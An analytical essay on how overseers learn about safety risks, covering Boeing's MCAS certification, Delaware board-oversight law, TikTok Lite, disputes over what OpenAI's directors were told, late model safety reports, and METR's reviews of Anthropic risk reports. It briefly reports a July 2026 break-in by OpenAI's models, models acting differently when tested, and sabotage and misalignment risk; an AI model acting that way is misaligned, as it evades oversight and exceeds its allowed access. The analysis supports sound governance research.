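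In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis depended on the assumption that pilots would respond within about four seconds. The FAA accepted the analysis, and the House committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared the test result with the agency. The National Transportation Safety Board (2019) added that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to MCAS without simulating all the alarms that a failed sensor would set off at the same time.

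### How delegation shaped the channel

About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the unit that acted for the FAA, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. At first the FAA kept some decisions, but by the end of the programme it had handed most of the 737 MAX's certification plans to the unit.

Several of these employees had relevant doubts. In 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but the concern did not reach the FAA. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of the employees who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House committee that reported these figures called the arrangement "conflicted representation". A safety employee at an AI company is in a similar position when they can reach the board or a regulator only through a manager who wants to launch.

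The Inspector General's second report (2021) concluded that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came three months later, and the FAA then grounded the MAX for 20 months.

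The House committee blamed Boeing, but it also criticised FAA managers for overruling their own technical experts at the company's request on other safety questions. More frequent reports from Boeing would not have solved that problem.

### What the 2020 reform law requires

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers of large airliners must now give the FAA safety-critical information directly, even if the agency has delegated the related work. This includes:

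- how any system works, and how it can fail, if it can change the plane's flight path or speed without a command from the crew
- any failure that the manufacturer expects could have hazardous or catastrophic results
- any handling problem that would break the rules without software to correct it
- the safety assessments for these systems

MCAS would have fallen under most of these headings. The manufacturer must also report newly discovered information and design changes that would materially alter what it has submitted. If this duty had applied in 2016, Boeing would have had to report the increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees when it happened. A manufacturer that knowingly breaks the disclosure rules can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, the same maximum as in California's AI law.

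The law also changed how information reaches the FAA. The agency must approve the manufacturer's employees who act on the agency's behalf, and it is illegal for the manufacturer's supervisors to interfere with their work. For critical systems, the agency must check assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates the remaining review.

An expert panel created by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's restructuring had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation against employees who acted for the FAA. It also found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Legal protection helps employees who have already decided to speak up, but it takes longer to convince others that doing so is safe.

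### What Delaware law expects of directors

The MAX also exposed gaps in what Boeing's directors knew. Most large American companies are Delaware corporations, as are several leading AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so Delaware's courts decide what their directors must do to stay informed.

The main rule comes from *Caremark* (1996), in which Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an adequate system for bringing important information to them. The case involved a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after allegations of illegal payments to doctors. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that shareholders can sue on two grounds, that the directors utterly failed to set up a reporting system or that they set one up and then consciously ignored it.

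Shareholders rarely win such cases because they have to show bad faith. A board that made a reasonable attempt at oversight is not liable, even if the attempt failed. For two decades, courts dismissed most of these claims early.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) gave the duty more force. The ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Managers had received alarming test results, but the minutes showed no sign that the directors heard about them. Blue Bell argued that it followed food-safety regulations and that government inspectors visited its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this did not show oversight by the board, which had to make its own effort to monitor a risk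 the court called "mission critical".

In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn applied this reasoning to Boeing and let the shareholders' claims against the directors proceed on both grounds. No board committee had specific responsibility for aircraft safety, the board did not discuss it regularly, and managers reported on it when they chose to. After the Lion Air crash, according to the complaint, the directors treated the accident mainly as a public-relations problem and accepted management's assurances. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. The company also agreed to add a director with safety experience and appoint an ombudsman for employees who did work for the FAA.

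The judges in *Marchand* and the Boeing case ruled before any trial, assuming that the shareholders' allegations were true and deciding only that the cases could continue. The rulings still give directors fairly clear guidance on what a court will look for: a committee responsible for the central safety risk, a regular place for that risk on the agenda, a rule about what managers must escalate, and minutes showing that this happened.

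The board of a frontier AI company could hardly argue that the safety of its models is not a central risk. Directors who hear about safety only when the chief executive raises it are in much the same position as Boeing's directors were. But the duty to oversee such risks only weakly guarantees that directors will be informed before a launch. It sets no deadline and does not require them to make the right decision, and shareholders normally sue only after a disaster has damaged the company. Delaware courts have also applied the duty mainly to breaches of law and have been reluctant to punish directors for misjudging business risks. New laws on frontier models may therefore strengthen it by turning some safety failures into legal violations.

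### TikTok Lite and the missing risk assessment

Article 34 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess their systemic risks every year and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The EU has already enforced the requirement to assess risks before launching such a feature.

In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain. The app gave users points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and they could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. The European Commission was concerned that the scheme could be addictive, particularly for children. On 17 April it gave TikTok 24 hours to produce the risk assessment the company should have completed before the launch.

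TikTok missed the deadline. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and said it intended to suspend the rewards programme across the EU. TikTok suspended the programme two days later. It also committed to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get around this promise. On 5 August, 105 days after the case began, the Commission made these commitments binding and closed the case. It imposed no fine and made no final finding that TikTok had broken the law.

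Because TikTok did not produce an assessment on time when asked, and should already have prepared it, the Commission could act quickly without proving that the rewards had harmed anyone. A duty to prepare an assessment can therefore be valuable even if the company does not have to submit it in advance.

But the outcome also depended on officials knowing about the feature, because TikTok had launched it publicly, and on TikTok being able to switch it off within days. Officials would not learn in this way about an AI model that a company used only internally, and a company could not switch off a model whose weights people had already downloaded. The platform also makes the initial decision about whether a feature is likely to have a critical impact. If it decides wrongly, the regulator may find out only after the launch, as it did here.

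### How far the comparison with AI holds

Rules on reporting changes transfer to AI fairly easily. The MAX's certification went wrong largely because an early description became false and Boeing did not correct it for the people relying on it. AI developers also keep changing models after testing begins, by training them further, connecting them to new tools or letting them work longer without supervision. The test in the nuclear plant rule, whether a change makes a known type of accident more likely or a new type possible, is a practical way to decide which changes matter.

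However, that rule needs a detailed baseline. A plant owner can judge whether an increase in risk is "more than minimal" because the plant's safety analysis already describes possible accidents and their consequences. A system card with a few test scores would not support that comparison. A good safety case might, and the EU's Model Report comes closer to doing so than most existing documents.

Penalties for omitting information should also work for AI, because they do not require a way to measure AI risk. A regulator can establish that a company had a test result and failed to send it, even if experts disagree about what it meant. The duty to send all existing data on a new chemical works this way. An AI rule of this kind would need to define which tests are relevant, since a developer may run thousands of evaluations during training.

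The approval standards are much harder to copy. Drug reviewers can ask for controlled trials because researchers broadly agree on how to run them and interpret the results. AI evaluators still disagree about how to draw out a model's abilities. Unlike a drug, a model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. An agency required to certify AI models as safe might have to choose between refusing nearly all of them and approving them on weak evidence.

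A review of 6 to 10 months makes sense for a drug that doctors may prescribe for decades, but an AI model could stop being among the best available before such a review ends. This argument against copying drug approval applies less to the 30-day wait before drug trials, especially if reviewers start work before the formal period begins, as in the FDA's pilot.

Finally, most regulators review a product for a limited set of purposes. The FDA decides whether a drug is safe in its proposed use, and the FAA knows that an airliner will carry passengers between airports. A general-purpose model may write school essays, find software vulnerabilities and design experiments for the same customer. A developer can't assess every use in advance, but it can specify the access and permissions it has assessed. An overseer could then require a new notice when the developer goes beyond them, much as the EPA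 does when a company plans a significant new use for an existing chemical.

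## Cases in which OpenAI's overseers were not informed

Former OpenAI directors have described several occasions in 2022 and 2023 when management did not tell them about a release, or gave them wrong information about a safety review. Much of the evidence became public through a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of abandoning its non-profit mission. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) reports that thousands of pages came out in January 2026, including partial depositions of Altman and the former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

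KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and Altman and that Musk said he would appeal. The verdict does not settle whether the directors were properly informed, because the case was about Musk's donations and OpenAI's charitable purpose. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, thought part of McCauley's testimony was irrelevant to Musk's claims.

In those years a non-profit board controlled OpenAI's commercial arm and could dismiss the chief executive. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever sat on the board and also helped run the company. When former directors say the board did not know something, they mean its outside members.

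### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She repeated this in a deposition that jurors watched in May 2026, testifying that she had seen screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She took this as a sign that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company.

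Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of communication. It was the first concern about Altman she raised inside the company. Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). But she and Toner agree on the main point.

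Reports of Zilis's testimony differ on when the board was concerned. Khaleej Times says this was in the run-up to the launch, which would mean the directors knew something was coming. The longer quotation in Robertson and colleagues reads more like a complaint made afterwards, and only that version fits Toner's account.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined OpenAI's board after Toner and McCauley left, have argued that the launch did not seem important at the time. They wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that ChatGPT began as a research project on how useful the company's models were in conversation. It ran on GPT-3.5, a model that had already been available for more than eight months. Mezha (2024) also describes the launch as relatively quiet and says that ChatGPT then spread through users and word of mouth. Altman has said that he disagrees with Toner's recollection and that he had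 discussed release plans with the board.

This argument explains why managers might not have thought to tell the directors, but it does not contradict Toner's claim that they didn't. It also relies on the idea that the release was minor because the underlying model was old. But the November 2022 release widened access by letting anyone use the model free of charge and without writing code. By a widely cited estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months later. A rule like the EPA's on significant new uses could cover such a launch even if a rule that applies only to new models did not.

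Hardly anyone foresaw ChatGPT's growth, so a notice sent to the directors in November 2022 might have described a small experiment, and they would probably have let it go ahead. Even so, OpenAI could have told them on a single page the launch date, who would have access, how ChatGPT differed from GPT-3.5, what testers had found and what would lead the company to withdraw it. OpenAI had no published safety framework requiring this, and it released the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023.

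The directors did hear about some release plans. On 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, Altman emailed the board that he wanted to release a language model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He hoped to do so before OpenAI's competitor Stability or anyone else did, and promised further discussion at the next board meeting. Willison reproduces part of the email from the trial record. In that passage, Altman gives commercial reasons for the release but no assessment of its risks. OpenAI did not release such a model at the time.

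### The joint safety board and the test in India

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, was building OpenAI's models into its own products, so the two companies had set up a Deployment Safety Board with members from both. In its AI safety policies of October 2023, Microsoft dated the board's procedures to 2021. A model that exceeded the capability thresholds the companies had agreed on needed a joint review before its first release or a later deployment.

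On paper, this gave the joint board power to approve a release or withhold approval. But the board was a committee of company representatives whose power rested on an agreement between the companies, and it could not physically stop Microsoft from using a model that Microsoft already had. A few Microsoft teams had access to the code and weights of OpenAI's models, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Lokmat Times.

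In November 2022 Microsoft publicly tested an early form of Bing Chat in India under the codename "Sidney". Some users complained about its behaviour, but the test drew little attention until the following February, when Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* described it.

The Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey later gave a fuller account, based on insiders' accounts, in a book about OpenAI. She reported that Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, and nobody had told OpenAI's directors. The outside directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Altman had attended the meeting without mentioning the test. This looks bad if he already knew that Microsoft had skipped the review, but he may not have known.

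In June 2024 a Microsoft spokesman told the New York Times that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the newspaper published his denial, he corrected it and acknowledged that Bing had run a small test that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. He said the joint board had not reviewed the test beforehand but had approved it later. The claim that the test began without the board's review is fairly secure, since the company with the most reason to deny it confirmed it.

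Microsoft should have asked the joint board for approval before the test and given it evidence about how the model behaved, but it did not. OpenAI's directors should then have been told promptly that their partner had used an unreleased model without that approval, and they were not. Even after the test had begun, the directors could have pressed Microsoft to wait, because it did not announce the new Bing until February 2023. According to the same Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI's staff had warned Microsoft to go slowly with the Bing chatbot, and Microsoft launched it anyway.

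### Three GPT-4 enhancements

In the clearest example of a wrong assurance, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's reporting. Toner asked for evidence and found that the joint board had approved only one.

Altman may have known that his statement was false, or he may have misunderstood the joint board's position, for example by treating a request still under review as an approval. The joint board's written decisions could help show which explanation is correct. Either way, the directors were discussing two features that they wrongly believed had passed a safety review.

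A false assurance can be worse than silence, because a director who has been told that a specialist committee approved a feature has little reason to ask about it. Toner found the error only because she asked for proof. She wouldn't have needed to ask if the joint board had sent its decisions straight to the directors.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified under oath that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, according to Futurism. Asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Hagey identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo and reports that Murati checked with OpenAI's top lawyer, who had given no such clearance. The false statement was made to an executive, but if she had acted on it, the safety board would not have reviewed the model.

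Murati's testimony carries some weight because she was not trying to remove Altman permanently. She said she had wanted him to remain chief executive, and she pressed the directors to justify dismissing him. But she has since founded a competing company, which gives her a conflict of interest.

### The board crisis of November 2023

The directors' distrust led to an attempt to replace Altman. Toner testified that it began when Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow director, approached her with serious concerns. She described a pattern of behaviour, including problems with honesty, rather than a single decisive event. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* calls the India test one of the red flags.

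Sutskever set out his concerns in a 52-page memo to the three outside directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. In his October 2025 deposition (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), he said he did not send it to Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Much of the material came from Murati, often as screenshots, and Sutskever had not checked all of it with the other people involved. He acknowledged that some of what he had thought he knew was second-hand.

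The memo gave the outside directors information that had not come through the chief executive, but it was an accusation, and they received it only after trust had broken down. If the directors had had regular access to safety staff and to the joint board's decisions, they could have checked individual claims months earlier, when a correction or a delayed feature might have been enough.

On 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman. In their announcement, they said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but they gave no examples. According to Silicon UK, Toner later said that all four had concluded they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". Most of OpenAI's employees, eventually including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and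 McCauley left the board.

The directors also communicated poorly. They had kept their plan from most of the people whose support they needed, including Microsoft. Murati testified that the directors "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and that she feared the company would fall apart. According to Lopatto (2026), Altman told the jury that he had objected at the time to the "terrible way" they carried out the decision.

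According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley told the court that doubts had grown about whether the non-profit board meaningfully oversaw the commercial company. The directors could remove the chief executive, but without reliable information on particular launches, they had trouble exercising more limited forms of oversight.

### What the outside review concluded

After Altman's return, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the firm's conclusions but not a full report.

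The lawyers found that a breakdown in trust had led to Altman's dismissal. They concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that his conduct did not require his removal. They also criticised the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond.

When Toner gave her account in 2024, OpenAI replied with another of the review's conclusions, that Altman's dismissal "was not based on concerns regarding product safety or security", the pace of development or OpenAI's finances (Fortune, 2024). Taylor and Summers went slightly further in their article, writing that WilmerHale had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern "necessitated" replacing Altman (Channel Futures, *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*).

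These conclusions are compatible with most of what Toner has said. She has said that the directors stopped believing Altman, and she has not claimed that they removed him because they found a dangerous product. The review covered why the directors dismissed Altman and whether they had to. The published conclusions do not establish when the outside directors learned of ChatGPT or how many GPT-4 enhancements the joint board had approved. Zilis testified that she was most troubled that, in her view, WilmerHale had not told the public what really happened. A fuller report could have settled several of these disputes two years before the trial.

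When Musk's lawyer told Altman in court that business associates had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman answered, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Musk was a competitor who wanted the court to remove Altman from his job, so his lawyers had a strong incentive to choose the most damaging examples.

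### The dismissals of October 2026

A more recent dispute concerns what staff may tell an outside evaluator. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI announced on 9 October that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details of what they had done.

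Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face, and Korbak said talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers' letter about the dismissals said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

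Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher may have permission to speak to an evaluator and still send a document that the rules prohibit sharing. A company may also apply a vague confidentiality rule more strictly when the information is embarrassing. To judge, an outsider would need to know what the researchers sent, what OpenAI's rules said about it, and whether a manager had approved similar exchanges before.

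This case is weaker evidence of an uninformed overseer than the earlier ones, because METR published its detailed report on the break-in in late August and neither side has said that OpenAI withheld a particular finding from METR. The concern is whether employees will raise safety problems in the future. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers warned that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged employees from speaking freely and disagreeing openly about safety.

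Even a modest drop in employees' openness can make evaluators much less likely to hear about a problem. Suppose ten employees know about a serious problem, and each independently has a 30% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The chance that at least one mentions it is about 97%. If the dismissals cut each person's chance to 5%, the overall chance falls to about 40%. These numbers are invented, and employees' decisions are rarely independent, but the directors' discovery of the India test did depend on one employee deciding to speak up.

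California's SB 53 may not protect such conversations, because private evaluators such as METR are not among the people and authorities it lists. The developer and the evaluator could address this in an agreement that specifies which material employees may share without asking, who decides on the rest and how quickly, and how an employee can appeal. The value of OpenAI's protocols for embedded evaluators will also depend partly on whether staff believe they can follow them without risking their jobs.

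### How the failures differ

The cases from 2022 and 2023 fall into three groups, which need different remedies.

| Kind of failure | Case | What the overseer should have received | What it received | How the truth came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | ChatGPT launch | Outside directors: the launch date, access, changes and test results | By Toner's and Zilis's accounts, nothing in advance | Posts on Twitter |
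| False or mistaken assurance | GPT-4 enhancements | Directors: the joint board's actual decisions | A statement that it had approved all three | Toner asked for proof |
| False or mistaken assurance | Murati's account of a model skipping review | Internal safety board: the model and its test results | Not clear from the testimony; Murati was told that no review was needed | Murati asked OpenAI's lawyer |
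| Partner acting outside the process | GPT-4 test in India | Joint board: a request for approval. Directors: prompt notice of the breach | No request before the test; nothing from management at the board meeting | An employee told a director |

The obvious way to ensure that directors learn of releases is a rule requiring the company to notify them, provided that it defines a release broadly enough to include a new interface for an old model. Such a rule would not have helped with the GPT-4 enhancements, because Altman did tell the directors about those, and they needed to hear the joint board's decisions directly from that board.

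A partner is harder to control because OpenAI's policies do not bind Microsoft's staff. OpenAI could withhold the weights until the review is complete. If the partner already has the weights, the contract could require it to report every outside test directly to both companies' boards and penalize it for failing to do so. The partner's engineers could still ignore the rule, but they would have more reason to check before starting a test.

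The October dismissals concern employees' freedom to correct the record when overseers lack information or receive a false account. They do not belong in any of these groups, because no one has shown that either happened to METR.

### How far the cases can be generalised

Nobody knows how often such failures occur, because the public record does not list every launch, safety decision and notice. Lawyers and journalists also have little reason to publicise a report that reached the directors on time. Four lapses would be alarming if OpenAI's overseers had been owed only five reports in that period, but much less so if they had been owed 200.

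The cases are not independent of one another. They all occurred at OpenAI over about a year, most involve the same chief executive, and the same few people supplied much of the evidence. OpenAI has since changed its board and given its safety committee formal power to halt a release, so the cases are a poor guide to what its directors receive now.

These cases reveal even less about other developers. OpenAI's problems became public because its directors dismissed a famous chief executive, some directors later gave interviews, and a wealthy opponent obtained the company's records in court. Another developer could tell its directors less and still look much better from the outside if its board never received bad news, never quarrelled with management and never faced such a lawsuit.

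## Whether published safety reports arrived on time and complete

The failures at OpenAI became known through testimony, interviews and court records. Published reports are easier to check because anyone can compare what a developer promised with what it posted on its website and when. Researchers can do this for many companies at once, but they see only the documents that developers make public.

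### Scores for openness and for kept promises

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores how much companies disclose about their models, from the training data to the effects on users. A panel of experts graded companies' safety practices for the *AI Safety Index*, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in July 2026. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues looked for evidence that companies had kept eight promises from 2023, such as testing their models and reporting publicly on safety. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed the frameworks that companies published after the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

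| Study | Sample | Scoring method | Main numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | 13 companies | Points out of 100 for public disclosures | Average about 41; IBM highest with 95 |
| AI Safety Index | 9 companies, evidence up to 3 June 2026 | Seven reviewers grade six areas, using 37 indicators | C+ for Anthropic; C for OpenAI and Google DeepMind; F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral |
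| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies, evidence up to 31 December 2024 | 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the promises | Average 54%; OpenAI highest with 83%, Apple lowest with 13% |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 safety frameworks | 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in other industries | Anthropic highest with 34% |

The transparency index's average was 58 a year earlier, but the drop since then may overstate how much less open developers have become. Stanford (2025) cautions that the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored four companies for the first time: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. New entrants can lower an average considerably. If nine returning companies averaged 50 and four new ones averaged 20 (invented numbers), the overall average would be 41, although the returning companies had lost only 8 points. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation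 Model Transparency Index* also notes that the 2025 average is 4 points higher than the first edition's in 2023.

A high score is weak evidence that a company reports dangerous capabilities well. IBM scored highest, though it does not build frontier models. The number of companies that reported their risk tests at release (4 of 13, as mentioned earlier) is more useful to an overseer.

The AI Safety Index covers more of what an overseer needs to know, but it depends more on judgement. The reviewers decide how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute publishes only the average of their grades. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. A company that disagrees with the institute about policy can therefore lose some credit no matter how carefully it tests its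 models.

Five companies answered the survey and received the five highest grades: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Companies with good practices may be more willing to describe them, or the reviewers may have marked down companies they knew little about. The grades do not show which explanation is right. In July 2025, after an earlier edition, Google DeepMind objected that its safety work went well beyond what the index captured.

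The institute's recommendations are more specific than its grades. It could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. It advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use, and to commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold.

### What a missing document can mean

Wang and colleagues gave a company a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised. A zero can therefore mean a broken promise or a kept promise that the company never publicly described. They acknowledge this problem, which arises because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything.

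The ambiguity matters most for the security of model weights. Companies scored an average of 17% on that commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft, and some signatories develop few models of their own. Apple, which came last overall, signed only in July 2024, about five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require a public report after a set period, such as six months, so that outsiders don't have to guess.

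The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they required companies to publish a safety framework. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also calls for companies' approaches to be "appropriately transparent to external actors, including governments". Sixteen companies signed in May 2024 and four joined later. The deadline for the original signatories was the Paris summit in February 2025. By late 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

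A published framework may commit a company to little. Stelling and colleagues scored frameworks on what they commit companies to do, not on whether the companies do it, and the best score, Anthropic's, was only about a third of the maximum. A company can also improve its record of keeping promises by making weaker ones. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system may be eroding before governments have a lasting replacement.

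These studies can miss safety information that companies share only with regulators. The institute gave Mistral an F and urged it to publish a full safety framework. But Mistral has signed the European code of practice, so the AI Office might hold a detailed framework that none of the reviewers had seen, or it might hold nothing. Reviewers cannot tell which from public documents, nor can they tell what a company's directors received.

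### Late and missing reports

A late report is easier to identify than a poor one, because this only requires comparing the report's publication date with the launch date. In three disputed releases from 2025, the report came after the launch or did not come at all, while the 2026 dispute is about safeguards.

| Model | Release | Safety report | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Model card in mid-April 2025 | The March release was experimental |
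| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No separate system card | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Model card on 20 August 2025 | None at launch, though an adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | With the release | The safeguards that critics said were missing were not required |

Google published its model card about three weeks after releasing its model, and xAI took about six weeks. By then, a researcher who spotted a weak test in either card could no longer influence the launch.

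The tests may have been on time even though the reports were late. If xAI's adviser was right, the company had results for Grok 4 well before it published them, and its executives could have read them before the launch.

California's SB 53, which requires a transparency report by release day, was not yet in force when Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 were released. It would have made the companies' explanations harder to defend. Under SB 53, calling a release experimental does not postpone the report, although a company might argue that it gave outsiders access mainly to evaluate the model. The law also defines a frontier model by its training compute, so a developer cannot exempt a model by calling it something less than frontier. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4.1's training compute, so outsiders would still have had to rely on the company to say whether the law applied.

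### The SB 53 allegation against OpenAI

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Within a week of the launch, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released it without the safeguards that the framework required at that level. If the allegation is true, OpenAI may have violated SB 53, which penalises large developers that break their own published frameworks.

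OpenAI told Fortune (2026) it was confident it had complied. It argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were needed only for a model that combined high cyber capability with the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability. The Midas Project replied that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

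The dispute is mainly about how to read the framework. OpenAI published the model's rating when it released the model, so outsiders could compare the launch with the company's promises. A developer that had kept the rating to itself would have been harder to accuse. However, a written promise offers little protection if the company can resolve each ambiguity in its own favour once a model is ready to sell.

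The California Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. By early December 2026, no investigation, fine or official finding on the allegation had become public. The office may have investigated and found no violation, may still be investigating, or may never have opened an investigation. Now that OpenAI has a separate framework for SB 53, a similar allegation based on the Preparedness Framework might be legally weaker.

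The law does not require a report for every serious event. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The public learned of the break-in because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

### METR's early reviews of Anthropic

Evaluators with access to unpublished material can check things that index compilers cannot. METR has had such access when reviewing several of Anthropic's risk reports, and its first findings were fairly favourable. METR (2025) obtained extra evidence while reviewing a report on sabotage, the risk that a model would undermine the work of the people using it. It judged Anthropic's redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on the sabotage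 risk posed by Claude Opus 4.6 and found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly.

METR was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of how employees used its models. METR (2026) concluded in May that the survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and its framing made the answers hard to interpret. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In a hypothetical survey of 20 people, one answer would be 5% of the total.

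METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that a model could speed up AI research substantially before it could automate the work completely.

Nevertheless, METR agreed that the risk was very low. Since the model's release, METR's own tests had suggested that the model could not automate research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. If METR had relied only on Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion. A director reading that report would have been given the right conclusion without adequate grounds for believing it.

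The review appeared at least nine weeks after the report, too late to affect the release of Opus 4.6. Anthropic planned to revise the report in response, so the criticism could still improve the public record.

### The August 2026 report and its private version

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also reported signs that AI was accelerating the company's research and described an internal system, "Model 2", that it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

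The public version of the report described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. Brinsa (2026), who compares the two versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

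The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to 2 and how uncertain the company was, so a reader could reasonably have imagined a figure of 1.3. A report can therefore mislead even if each sentence is defensible, and in this case only someone with the private version could tell. Anthropic's policy entitles its board to the full report, so the directors may have been better informed than the public.

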